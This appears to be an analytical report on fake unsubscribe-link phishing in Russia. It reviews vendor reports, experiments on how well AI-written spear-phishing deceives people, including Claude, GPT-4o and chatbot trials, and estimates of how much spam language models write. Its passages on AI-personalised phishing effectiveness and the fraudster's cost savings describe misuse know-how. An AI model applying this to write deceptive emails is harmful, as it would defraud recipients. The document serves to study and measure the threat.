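The campaign also needed little ingenuity, and either a language model or anyone who had received such a notice could have written its messages. Curierul Național's *Kaspersky a descoperit o campanie de phishing care imită mesaje Zoom* (2026) described the campaign as an example of spammers relying on simple, tested schemes in the hope that at least some will succeed.

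### Copies of brands that Russians use

Security companies have documented a number of fake websites aimed at Russian customers. www1.ru's *Мошенники стали массово создавать фишинговые сайты под видом китайского маркетплейса Poizon* (2025) reported that in June 2025 BI.ZONE found more than 20 sites posing as Poizon, a Chinese marketplace. Their addresses often differed only slightly from the real one. Shoppers paid the fraudsters directly for goods that never came, so the scam did not need a form to collect personal data. It did not need email either, since shoppers could reach the sites in other ways.

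The totals are much larger. BI.ZONE blocked more than 13,500 phishing domains in the first half of 2026, or about 75 a day, according to CNews' *Bi.Zone* (2026). The same article reported a shift from mass phishing to personalised attacks, which would fit Shcherbachenko's remark about personalised emails, but the number of domains can't confirm it. A fraudster can link to the same domain in one tailored message or a million identical ones, and someone with a hijacked mailing account doesn't need to register a domain for the sender line.

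Fraudsters also seem to be changing which brands they imitate. At the beginning of July, CNews reported that BI.ZONE had found fraudsters disguising their sites as large banks' sites less often. They may be imitating shops and services instead, which would fit a wave of fake newsletters, but this is a guess. However, less than two weeks later BI.ZONE described a platform that, according to Izvestia, had been used to imitate banks.

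In June 2026, BI.ZONE also reported an email phishing campaign in Russia that offered recipients extra earnings (CNews, *Эксперты Bi.Zone выявили фишинговую кампанию с обещанием дополнительного заработка*, 2026). On 30 July, the day of the RIA Novosti warning, F6, another Russian security company, announced a large fraud that used lookalike sites to steal from international companies (CNews, *B2B-скам*, 2026). Fraudsters evidently use lookalike domains regularly against both shoppers and businesses.

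Together, these reports describe every component of the unsubscribe scheme except the false unsubscribe link: forged addresses of large organisations, copied designs, hijacked mailing accounts, and forms that collect personal and card details. A single Russian newsletter that combined them with such a link would confirm Shcherbachenko's warning, but the cases above used other bait, such as a purchase, a document or a job.

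### Where AI appears in the cases

Copying a company's logo and layout needs no AI, since a fraudster can reuse a real newsletter.

Criminals had also automated much of the work by 2023. Kaspersky's *The dark underbelly of messengers* (2023) described Telegram bots (programs that take commands in a chat) that created phishing pages and collected the data people entered. Later that year, The Hacker News' *Cybercriminals Using Telekopye Telegram Bot to Craft Phishing Scams* (2023) covered a report by Radek Jizba, a researcher at the security company ESET, on a bot called Telekopye that could produce phishing websites, emails and text messages. Its operators recruited newcomers through adverts and gave them different roles, much like a company. A fraudster with no design skills could therefore send a decent-looking fake in 2023, so a polished design in 2026 is poor evidence that a language model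 was used.

In June 2026 Kaspersky reported that attackers had begun to use an AI website-building platform in phishing against companies, according to CNews. The use of AI is easier to establish for a website than for an email, because a page built on a particular platform usually carries traces of it, often in the address, while advertising copy has no such marker. If investigators ever show that AI played a part in the Russian unsubscribe scheme, the evidence may well come first from the personal data form, not the email.

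Kaspersky also published an example of a phishing email created with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, in *Phishing Evolving with AI and Stealth* (2025). The example shows that the model can write such an email, but how much real phishing comes from these models would have to be measured.

By contrast, Kaspersky's detailed account of the Amazon SES attacks does not mention AI. The attackers' main advantage was a stolen key, which let their emails pass all the authentication checks. Passing those checks helps even a badly written email, because an email from a spoofed address may never arrive, however well written it is.

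### Who chooses the cases

The companies that publish these reports sell protection against the threats they describe. BI.ZONE credited its count of phishing domains to experts from one of its products, Digital Risk Protection, and its account of the campaign about extra earnings to experts from another, Mail Security. It markets Digital Risk Protection to companies worried about abuse of their brands and warns that leaks of customer data drive customers away. It released a new version of Mail Security in September, two months after its statement about the spoofing platform, and CNews' *BI.Zone Mail Security повысило точность обнаружения угроз и расширил возможности администрирования* (2026) described the new filtering methods. Securelist's article on Amazon SES ends by recommending "robust email security solutions".

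The companies' commercial interest affects which cases they report more than whether those cases are true. Kaspersky printed the headers of the Docusign email, and a rival that found a mistake in them would have reason to publicise it. But companies issue press releases about new techniques and usually just record further copies of old ones in a database, so a reader who knows phishing only from these reports will think it more inventive than it is. A trick as old and simple as the false unsubscribe link could easily be common and still go unreported.

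Kaspersky's cases from 2026 are mostly about companies, because attackers find company accounts valuable and companies pay for mail filters. Irina reads her newsletters in a personal mailbox, where these filters may never check them. Large mail services such as Yandex are best placed to count the fake newsletters sent to people like her, because they handle the messages and receive the complaints when someone marks one as junk.

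## Experiments on whether AI-written phishing deceives more people

Shcherbachenko told RIA Novosti that AI-written emails look very natural, which is partly a claim about how readers react to them. Researchers can test that claim without seeing any of the Russian emails. They usually do so through simulated phishing, in which they send people harmless imitations and record the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. Some researchers instead show people the emails and ask how suspicious they look, which is easier to arrange but less like reading email in a real inbox.

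AI can write a phishing email and also look up facts about the recipient to include in it. A system that does both may get far more clicks than ordinary spam, even if it writes no better than a person with the same facts. Much of the confusion about the published figures comes from attributing the extra clicks to the writing when the facts about the recipient may have caused them.

### The experiment with 101 people

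The best-known figures come from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through university campuses and mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. They learned only afterwards that the emails were imitation phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks.

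The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four groups:

- The control group received a piece of real spam about a paid research workshop, which the researchers had toned down until mail programs accepted it.
- The human expert group received an email that the researchers wrote themselves, using published advice on persuasion. It invited students to apply as research assistants, and everyone in the group got the same text.
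- For the AI group, a program searched the web for each person and compiled a profile. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email to fit it, for example by praising the recipient's latest paper and proposing a collaboration.
- The group with human help received emails made in the same way, except that two researchers could correct the profile or the text first.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, published in a journal by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues in 2026, reports the experiment's click rates to one decimal place. The group sizes below follow from those rates.

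| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The last column allows for chance. It uses Wilson's formula, which the researchers also chose for their error bars. For a click rate p among n people, the limits are

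(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

Of 26 people, 14 clicked in the AI emails, a rate of 53.8%. The true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

Combining the limits for each pair of groups gives a range for the difference between them. The AI emails beat the adapted spam by 17 to 61 percentage points, a solid result even for a small experiment. Compared with the human expert's emails, they did anywhere from about 26 points worse to about 26 points better. Heiding and colleagues wrote that the AI emails performed "on par" with the expert's. The counts were similar, but they are weak evidence that the two are equally good. The experiment was planned to detect a large effect, which takes only 100 to 125 participants. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five points, it would have needed nearly 1,600 people in each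 group.

An accident makes the comparison with the expert harder still. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended beyond the intended words to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. If the larger link attracted clicks, the expert email was actually less effective than the AI ones. But the difference may also have been due to chance, as the researchers pointed out, and 11 people are too few to tell.

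The AI emails edited with human help differed little from the emails written by AI alone. The researchers changed the text of about half the emails in the human-help group, usually by only one or a few words, and each AI group got 14 clicks.

It is also unclear how many participants read their mail. Only 60 of the 101 claimed their reward within a week or clicked a link, so Heiding and colleagues suggested that the real click rates might be higher. That is possible, but dividing the clicks by 60 would overstate the rates, because everyone who clicked was automatically counted among the 60.

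### What "54% against 12%" compares

People often quote just two of these figures, 54% for AI and 12% for ordinary phishing. *SoK*, a systematic review of research on AI-written phishing (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), opens with the claim, cited to an industry report, that AI-enabled phishing operations achieved click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. The figures almost certainly come from Heiding's experiment. If so, this claim about what criminals achieve is based on a result from 52 people with university ties.

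The comparison is between a personalised email and a generic one. The AI emails discussed the recipient's own research and invited them to take part in more of it, while the control emails advertised a paid workshop. The emails differed in who wrote them, how much the writer knew and what they offered, and any of these could account for the 42-point gap. The 12% may also be too high for ordinary phishing, because the researchers excluded messages that mail filters had blocked. That is reasonable for measuring how people react, but real spam has to get past the filters first.

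The human expert is a better comparison for judging the quality of the AI's writing, and both scored 54%. But the comparison is still uneven, because the AI had a profile of each person, while the expert email relied only on its readers belonging to the academic world. The AI may have written worse than the expert and made up for it with the extra facts, or an offer on the right general subject may be enough, with further detail adding little. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group received a generic email written by AI, which would be the most useful comparison for studying fake newsletters.

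Participants' explanations give some support to the idea that personal facts matter. About 40% of the answers in the AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The AI and expert emails did equally well on presentation, which covered spelling, grammar and layout. Heiding and colleagues sorted the answers together, without independent coders, so the percentages are rough.

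### AI against human writers

The previous generation of models did less well. *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, a 2023 experiment, compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails written using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a phishing message believable. Heiding and colleagues wrote a year later that several studies from that period had found AI needed human help to match experts. They also graded the AI's emails themselves and judged that the share needing no changes had risen from 25% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. They were grading their own tool's output, but the upward trend is believable.

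Chen and colleagues reviewed 56 core papers and reported conflicting results about effects on readers. One paper found that readers were more likely to click on AI-written phishing. Another, a 2023 study of cognitive biases, found human-written emails more effective. These results are hard to compare because the papers used different models, instructions and human writers, and AI can easily outperform a careless writer.

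Chen and colleagues also warned against taking convincing text as proof of effective phishing. Most of the studies they reviewed assess whether a model's output resembles plausible phishing, and fewer measure what an attacker wants, such as clicks, disclosed data or payments. They added that someone can recognise that AI wrote an email without realising that it is a fraud. This matters for Shcherbachenko's warning because honest companies also use AI to write marketing, so customers can't identify a fake just by recognising AI text.

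The largest test described in this literature involved about 9,000 people at a large university, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026). The emails appeared to come from inside the university, and those written by a language model were as effective as those written by communications professionals. A tie with that many recipients is considerably stronger evidence than a tie with 50. The comparison also suits the Russian case, since communications professionals are roughly the kind of people who write a company's newsletters.

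The evidence suggests that a good model can match a competent human writer, but gives little reason to think that AI text on its own deceives several times as many people. Newer models may well do better than these results suggest, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about two years old when RIA Novosti published its warning.

### A trial with older volunteers

Students and researchers are not typical victims of fraud. In 2025 the news agency Reuters worked with Fred Heiding on a trial with 108 older Americans. Reuters described the trial in *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, which Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade site, reprinted on 15 September. The unpaid volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. They had agreed to receive several emails for a behavioural study.

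Reporters picked the nine emails that seemed likeliest to deceive from several dozen written by five chatbots. About 11% of the volunteers clicked, or roughly 12 people (95% interval about 6% to 18%). The five emails that drew clicks were two by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Nobody clicked on an email by ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Reuters said the trial could not rank the chatbots, and a dozen clicks across nine emails are indeed too few to do so.

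The trial included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made any difference. For context, Reuters cited a figure from Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of test emails to their own employees in a year and fooled the recipients with 5.8% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with the trial's 11%, which is a share of people, each of whom received several emails, rather than a share of emails. If each volunteer got three and nobody clicked twice, the rate per email would be under 4%, lower than Proofpoint's. The reporters acknowledged that their selection of emails raised the result, though a criminal would presumably select the best emails too.

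One of the emails, which resembled a marketing message, told Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, that he might be eligible for a programme offering discounts on groceries and household services. He clicked, though he said he didn't really need a discount and could not explain why he had. People open offers out of habit, and his case shows that a dull but plausible offer can be enough to get a click.

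### How much personal details add

Personalisation raised click rates long before language models existed. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, May 2026) cites an older result in which information from a target's social network raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. AI has made it easier to research targets in this way, and the paper examines what a model can do with public Instagram posts.

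The researchers had five language models write 17,916 emails based on 200 public profiles. They sent none of these to the people profiled. They recruited 70 Americans online and showed each of them screenshots of five emails. Half saw three AI-written phishing emails, and the other half saw three real phishing emails from the collection of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Everyone also saw two harmless business emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse.

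On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the AI phishing emails an average of 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Those who judged the AI emails gave the harmless ones an average of 3.11, so they found the AI phishing less suspicious than honest mail. However, the harmless emails were old messages from strangers at an energy company, which makes them an odd basis for comparison.

The real phishing probably had a disadvantage too, because it came from a collection of emails that people had reported as phishing. People are more likely to report a clumsy fake than one that fools them, so the collection may include little of the best human-written phishing. The researchers also extracted only the plain subject lines and text, which may have removed logos and layout that some of the emails depended on. The raters were not the targets, so they could see that an email mentioned a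 birthday or a hobby but didn't know whether the detail was true. The real recipient would notice a mistake at once.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues credited the advantage of their AI emails mainly to the social media context and less to fluent writing. They based this on a separate assessment in which language models rated the AI emails and real phishing emails, and people checked a sample. Depending on the model, 75% to 92% of the AI emails were rated as personalised, compared with 8.6% of the real ones. The gaps were smaller for technical sophistication and for how specific the requested action was. But the models also rated practically all of the AI emails as natural in their language, compared with 51% of the real ones. The researchers left this 49-point gap out of their argument, although natural language is the most obvious measure of fluency. It was also among the largest differences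 when the human participants rated the emails. The study therefore supports Shcherbachenko's point about natural language better than the researchers' conclusion suggests, at least when AI emails are compared with the clumsy phishing that people report.

A typical email used one or two true details from the person's posts, such as a recent trip, and the model invented most of the other names and places. This fits what Nazarenko said in July about convincing emails that still get the recipient's city or company wrong.

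In *Engineered Persuasion*, published in September 2026, Francia, Hansen and colleagues examined whether more detail about the recipient makes phishing emails more effective. They asked 180 working Americans about their jobs and had the model GPT-4o write phishing emails for each of them at four levels of detail. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the most detailed emails could also include a coworker's name and a shared project. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

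| Detail available to the model | Convincing, out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Name and job title added | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Responsibilities added | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Coworker and project added | 64.3 | 43.0% |

These percentages are stated intentions, so they shouldn't be compared with Heiding's click rates. In nearly a third of the answers to the vaguest emails, participants said they would open the link even though they knew the message was fake, so they were clearly imagining themselves in another situation. The comparison between levels of detail is more useful. Only the most detailed emails differed clearly from the least detailed ones in how many people said they would open the link. Adding a name and job title may have helped a little, but the result is also compatible with no effect.

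The coworker's name seems to account for most of the effect, and to have persuaded people more than accurate facts about their job did. Of the 358 ratings at the highest level, 300 were for emails in which a named person mentioned the coworker, and participants chose to open the link in 47.3% of those. The published figures imply that they chose to open it in only about 12 of the other 58, or 21%, a lower rate than for emails that mentioned only the workplace. This is a hint at most, because the model chose who the sender would be and 58 is a small number.

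Personal details could also make an email less convincing. One participant who didn't write lesson plans received a message about them, and another read about an events team that their employer didn't have. Francia and colleagues found that about a third of the comments on personalisation were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or too vague. Emails that appeared to come from a department or organisation were the least effective, with 31.0% of answers choosing to open the link. That comparison was unplanned, however, and it may not apply to fake newsletters, since people expect those to come from an organisation such as a shop.

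A language model wrote all the emails in the survey, so the survey doesn't show whether a person would have written better ones.

### The cost of an email

If AI roughly equals a competent writer, its main advantage to a fraudster should be lower cost. Heiding and colleagues took an average of about 34 minutes per person to research four people and write to each by hand. Their program did the same for about four cents.

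They then estimated a fraudster's hourly profit. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136, based on industry estimates. They found no credible data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used the rates at which honest online marketing turns visitors into customers, with a middle value of 2.35%. This makes an expert email worth 0.542 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.73, and an AI email $1.72. The model assumes that each expert email takes half an hour and each AI email one minute. After subtracting sending costs and the world average wage of $2.25 an hour, the expert makes about $1.20 an hour and the AI user about $98. The difference comes from speed, since the two emails earn practically the same amount.

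This is a serious change for spear phishing. The estimate is less convincing as a description of the experiment, because the expert didn't spend half an hour on each recipient. All 24 people got the same email, so the half hour works out to 75 seconds each, close to the minute allowed for the AI. Heiding and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that one text worked because everyone belonged to a university, whereas a more mixed audience would need a new email for every type of reader. That is a fair answer when the lure is a research job, but it doesn't apply to a discount on raincoats, which can go to anybody.

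The researchers estimated that building the automated program costs $16,120, and calculated that a fraudster would have to target about 2,800 people to recover that sum at the most favourable conversion rate and about 46,000 at the least favourable. A fraudster who sends the same fake newsletter to a leaked address list doesn't need such a program, and AI saves them perhaps an hour of writing, or a few minutes of copying.

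### Fake newsletters in Russian

The results of Heiding's experiment, the Reuters trial and the two studies from 2026 apply only partly to the Russian scheme. All four used emails in English, and none tested an imitation of a retailer's newsletter or a fake unsubscribe link.

The language probably matters least. A model that writes good English marketing copy also writes good Russian, so the finding that it can match a professional is likely to hold for a short advert. But this skill adds little for a fraudster who can copy Zontograd's real newsletter. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found a wide gap between AI and clumsy phishing, so that result applies mainly to fraudsters with poor Russian.

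The effect of appearance is a bigger unknown, because Heiding's emails contained no graphics. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion, since the researchers wrote from their own domain. In a fake newsletter, the logo and product pictures may reassure people before they read the text. An experiment with plain text can't show how much the wording adds when the design is already familiar.

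The biggest difference is why people click. Heiding's participants clicked because they wanted a research position, and Gan clicked on a discount, but Irina clicks because she wants the emails to stop. Using AI to make the raincoats more appealing would therefore work against the fraudster, at least if the only trap is the unsubscribe link. The email has to look genuine and be slightly unwelcome, and companies have written emails like that for decades without AI. There is modest support for Sheikin's view that irritation works where fear might not. Among the AI emails that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested, those meant to frighten the reader were rated among the most suspicious and those that impersonated someone trusted among the least, though each type received only 15 ratings.

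A click is less of a success in this scheme than in the experiments, because the fraudsters still need Irina to complete the form. Heiding and colleagues said they still wanted to measure what happens after the click. A proper test of the unsubscribe trick would send some people a copied newsletter and others an AI-written one, and count how many began to type a phone number into the form. At that stage, the fraudsters rely on one polite sentence about "identification" to persuade people.

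## Measurements of AI-written text in real spam and phishing

Experiments can show how well AI-written phishing works on people, but not how often fraudsters use it. To measure that, researchers need a large collection of real fraudulent mail and a way to tell which messages a language model wrote. Identifying those messages is hard, and published estimates differ widely. For most of 2025, one security company put the share of AI-written phishing below 5%, while another reported some use of AI in more than 80%.

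### Half of spam, a seventh of targeted fraud

The most careful estimate comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran et al., 2025), a paper for the Internet Measurement Conference. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, an American email security company, analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

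Spam emails carry no label showing whether a person or an AI wrote them, so the researchers relied on the date. People almost certainly wrote the spam sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. The researchers could therefore use those older emails to measure how often an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, wrongly flags human writing. Real spam is a better test of this than student essays or news articles. The researchers also had language models write a varied set of emails to see how many the detectors caught.

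They ran three detectors over the whole collection, and all three showed a steady rise in AI text after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise of the three, they estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least about 51% of spam and about 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to get money or information out of a company.

The baseline has two weaknesses. A few spammers may have used language models before ChatGPT, which would make the detector look slightly more error-prone than it is and the estimate slightly too low. Changes in human writing are a bigger concern. The baseline covers about nine months of 2022, and if spammers later moved to more formal subjects, a detector might flag more of their human-written emails. It is hard to believe that this accounts for half of all spam, but it could account for a few percentage points.

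The low figure for business email compromise may partly reflect how short these messages are, since short messages are easy to write without a language model and hard for a detector to judge. Microsoft found that in the second quarter of 2026, 87% to 92% of first messages in such frauds were generic openers like "Are you at your desk?"

Spammers seem to use the models mainly to edit their emails. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but conveyed about the same urgency. In a university statement reported by Wang in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025), Hao said attackers were improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

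The researchers also found groups of emails that made the same offer in different words, which is the advantage that seemed plausible for fake newsletters. Barracuda compared the practice to A/B testing, in which a marketer sends two versions of an advert and keeps the one that does better. That spammers tested the versions this way is a guess, because the emails show only the rewording and not what the spammers did with the results.

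The 51% is a share of emails, so one spammer who sends a hundred thousand reworded messages counts a hundred thousand times. The share of spammers who use AI may therefore be far below half. A message that a person drafted and a model tidied up can also count as AI-written. Barracuda's summary went slightly further than the paper by dropping the words "at least" and extending the result to "the average junk/spam folder", although most recipients in the data were in countries where English is widely spoken.

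### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. KnowBe4's *Analysis of Phishing Emails Shows High Likelihood They Were Written By AI* described one that the security company Abnormal used. For each word in an email, a language model ranks the words likely to come next. The tool colours the actual word green if it was among the model's top 10 guesses, yellow if it was in the top 100 and red if it was in the top 1,000. Mostly green text suggests that a machine wrote the email. KnowBe4, which sells security training and email filters, called one mostly green example "pretty damning".

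A mostly green result is weaker evidence of AI writing in marketing emails. The sentence "If you no longer wish to receive these emails, click here" would probably come out almost entirely green, and people were writing it long before language models existed.

Because detectors make mistakes in both directions, the share of emails they flag is not the share that AI wrote. The flagged emails consist of the AI-written ones that the detector caught and the human-written ones that it wrongly accused:

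flagged share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the proportion of AI-written emails that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the proportion of human-written emails that it flags. Rearranging gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose a mail service has 10,000 spam emails, of which a model wrote 4,000 (all the numbers here are invented). Its detector catches 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It therefore flags 3,200 AI emails and 300 of the 6,000 human ones. The service sees only the total of 3,500, or 35%. The formula gives (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40, the true share of AI-written emails.

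If a detector almost never flags human-written text, the share it flags as AI-written will tend to be too low, because it still misses some AI text. This is presumably why Hao and colleagues described their figures as minimums.

The correction works only if the assumed error rates hold for the mail being tested. If the same service ran its detector on Russian newsletters written entirely by people, it might wrongly flag 15% of them, because advertising copy is formal and repetitive. Using the old false positive rate of 5%, the service would calculate (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.75 and conclude that AI wrote about 13% of the newsletters, when the true share is zero.

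### The jump at the end of 2025

Hoxhunt trains employees to recognise phishing and gives them a way to report it. According to its annual *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026), AI-generated attacks made up less than 5% of the phishing its users reported in each of the first 11 months of 2025. The share rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January 2026.

Hoxhunt's analysts searched samples of reported emails, and the web pages they linked to, for signs that a model had built them. They did not rely on predictable wording. The strongest signs were comments in the code, such as "Main Content", that label the parts of a page and that the recipient never sees. Language models commonly produce neat code with descriptive labels. The analysts also noted polished grammar, emojis beside the important instructions, buttons with rounded corners and boxes with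 a thick left border.

Some of these signs are weak, because web designers also label their code and almost any large shop's newsletter has rounded buttons. A fraudster who copied Zontograd's real newsletter would also copy its code, so if the chain's marketing department had used AI, the fake could look AI-made even if the fraudster had changed only a link. Baker and Cartier were fairly open about the limits, describing their method as a search for emails "possibly executed via generative AI". The method also misses fraudsters who used a model for research or pasted its text into an old template.

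The December jump is probably real in some form, because the same method had given low figures for months. But criminals worldwide are unlikely to have all taken up language models in the same four weeks. A few large campaigns could have produced much of the rise, especially if they shared a template, which someone may have built with AI and sold to fraudsters who never used a model themselves. The "14x" increase that Hoxhunt advertised also depends on a November sample smaller than the later ones. Baker and Cartier's January figure was 16 points lower than December's, although they wrote that the trend had "held steady into 2026".

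Fake offers and promotions were the most common theme among the likely AI-made emails of November and December, at 18.6%, though the time of year probably raised the number. They promised free phones, car emergency kits and airline rewards. This theme is the closest in these measurements to the fake marketing emails in the Russian warning, but a free phone is a much less ordinary offer than 20% off a raincoat. Urgency was the emotion the emails exploited most often.

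Hoxhunt also found emails with unfilled placeholders such as "##victimdomain##", where the fraudster's software should have inserted the name of the recipient's company. Baker and Cartier took this as a sign that personalisation in AI phishing was not yet reliable, but the placeholders may just as well have come from ordinary mail merge.

### Where the 83% came from

The most widely repeated figure is much higher. According to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026), a March 2026 report on email security by Kaseya, which sells IT management software, cited "industry research" showing that 83% of phishing emails use AI content in some way. Kaseya also repeated the click-rate comparison from the experiment with 101 people. teiss' *Hackers using AI to generate phishing emails at scale, says Kaseya* gave the figure as "more than 83%" of phishing emails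 "containing AI-generated content".

The "more than 83%" figure almost certainly comes from research by KnowBe4, whose *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) gives 82.6% for the period from 15 September 2024 to 14 February 2025. That is slightly less than 83%, and the period ended a year before Kaseya's report.

The wording changed too. KnowBe4 wrote that the emails "utilized AI", while its announcement, carried in Security Today's *82 Percent of Phishing Emails Used AI* (2025), said they "exhibited some use of AI". Neither phrase means that a model wrote the text. KnowBe4 did not explain in the report how it recognised AI use, so nobody outside the company can check the number or apply the correction above.

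The context of KnowBe4's report suggests that it defined signs of AI broadly. The company discussed AI mainly in connection with polymorphic phishing, meaning campaigns of emails that differ only in small details. It reported signs of AI in 90.9% of the polymorphic emails it inspected from 2024. But its examples of subject lines end in random strings such as "#0xbar#ag6qc", which a line or two of ordinary code can generate. Microsoft described a campaign on 1 June 2026 that reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The sender used the programming language Python to insert a different executive's name, recipient and tracking code into each message. Microsoft called this automation and did not attribute the text to AI.

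KnowBe4 wrote that 76.4% of phishing attacks in 2024 had at least one polymorphic feature, but the highest share in its monthly chart for that year is 74.3%. A yearly share can't be higher than the highest monthly share, so the two figures conflict unless they count different things.

A year later, KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) gave a higher figure, calling 85.8% of phishing attacks over the previous six months "AI driven". It described criminals using AI to research targets, vary links and attachments, address recipients by name and match a company's brand. A definition that broad could also include the work of ordinary mailing software. In 2025, KnowBe4 had put the share for 2024 at 73.8%, but Paubox's *86% of phishing campaigns now use AI as attacks expand beyond email* gave KnowBe4's figure for that year as 80%. KnowBe4 may have recounted or widened the definition.

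### Why the figures are so far apart

| Source | Mail counted | What counted as AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam that Barracuda detected | Text that a model wrote or polished | April 2025 | At least about 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise that Barracuda detected | Text that a model wrote or polished | April 2025 | At least about 14% |
| Baker and Cartier | Phishing that passed filters and that users reported | Signs in the text, layout or code | November 2025 | 4% |
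| Baker and Cartier | The same | The same | December 2025 | 56% |
| Baker and Cartier | The same | The same | January 2026 | 40% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing that its own filter detected | Any use of AI | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing that its products detected | "AI driven" attacks | Six months to spring 2026 | 85.8% |

The AI-written share differs widely by type of mail even within one study, at 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise. A fake newsletter with a data form belongs to neither category, but it looks like spam and a fraudster would send it in bulk, so the spam figure is probably the closer guide.

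Filters also distort the measured share of AI-written emails. For example, if AI wrote 100 of 1,000 phishing emails, a filter might stop 95% of the human-written ones, because many are old and familiar, but only 80% of the AI-written ones. Then 45 human-written and 20 AI-written emails would reach the inbox, and AI's share would rise from 10% to 31% without any change in what fraudsters send. Hoxhunt counts only emails that passed through filters and that an employee then found suspicious enough to report. If AI makes emails more convincing, people will report fewer of them, which lowers the measured share by an unknown amount.

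Most of the gap between Hoxhunt and KnowBe4 probably comes from their different definitions of AI use. Both could be right about the same emails if most came from criminals who used AI for something, but few contained text or code that a model had visibly written.

KnowBe4's figure is therefore weak evidence that AI writes four-fifths of phishing. The 51% figure is much better supported, but it was already more than a year old when RIA Novosti published its warning. The share was rising when the data ended, and models have since become cheaper and better, so a reasonable guess is that AI now writes well over half of English-language spam.

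### How much phishing there is

The share of phishing written with AI does not measure the total amount of phishing. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counted 1,069,681 phishing sites between April and June, 10.1% more than in the previous quarter. June alone had 425,808, the highest monthly total since April 2023. One of the group's members reported that 5.2% of attacks targeted shops and online retailers, compared with 29.1% for webmail and other online software.

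Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion email phishing threats in the same three months, but its monthly total fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June. The trends can differ because Microsoft counts emails, while APWG counts websites regardless of how many emails link to them. Emails linked to the Tycoon2FA phishing service numbered only a few million a month by then, too few for Microsoft's disruption of the service to explain the fall.

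APWG also counts email campaigns by their subject lines, and recorded 83,951 in the second quarter, up from 35,583 in the first. Fraudsters can raise this number without sending more mail by using AI to reword their subject lines or by adding random characters to them. The figure also depends on how many emails people report, and some mail systems now stop people from forwarding phishing emails to APWG on the grounds that the emails are dangerous.

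If AI has made phishing so cheap that criminals send far more of it, these totals should eventually rise. One quarter in which phishing sites rose and phishing emails fell isn't enough to tell whether that has happened. The totals also don't separate AI-written phishing from the rest, and none of them counts fake unsubscribe links.

### One click in 644

The only widely quoted measurement of dangerous unsubscribe links is DNSFilter's estimate, which Davis reported, that one click in 644 is dangerous. It circulated after TK Keanini, DNSFilter's chief technology officer, discussed the danger with The Wall Street Journal in June 2025. eSecurity Planet restated the figure as a share of links rather than clicks, writing that at least one in 644 unsubscribe links leads to a malicious link.

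The share of unsubscribe links that are dangerous could be much higher than the share of clicks that lead to dangerous sites. Most people unsubscribe from mail they recognise, so a popular shop's genuine link may receive thousands of clicks, while a fraudulent link in a junk folder receives none. The rate per click is more useful to an individual. If the estimate is right and applies to them, someone who unsubscribes from two lists a week would reach a potentially malicious site about once in six years.

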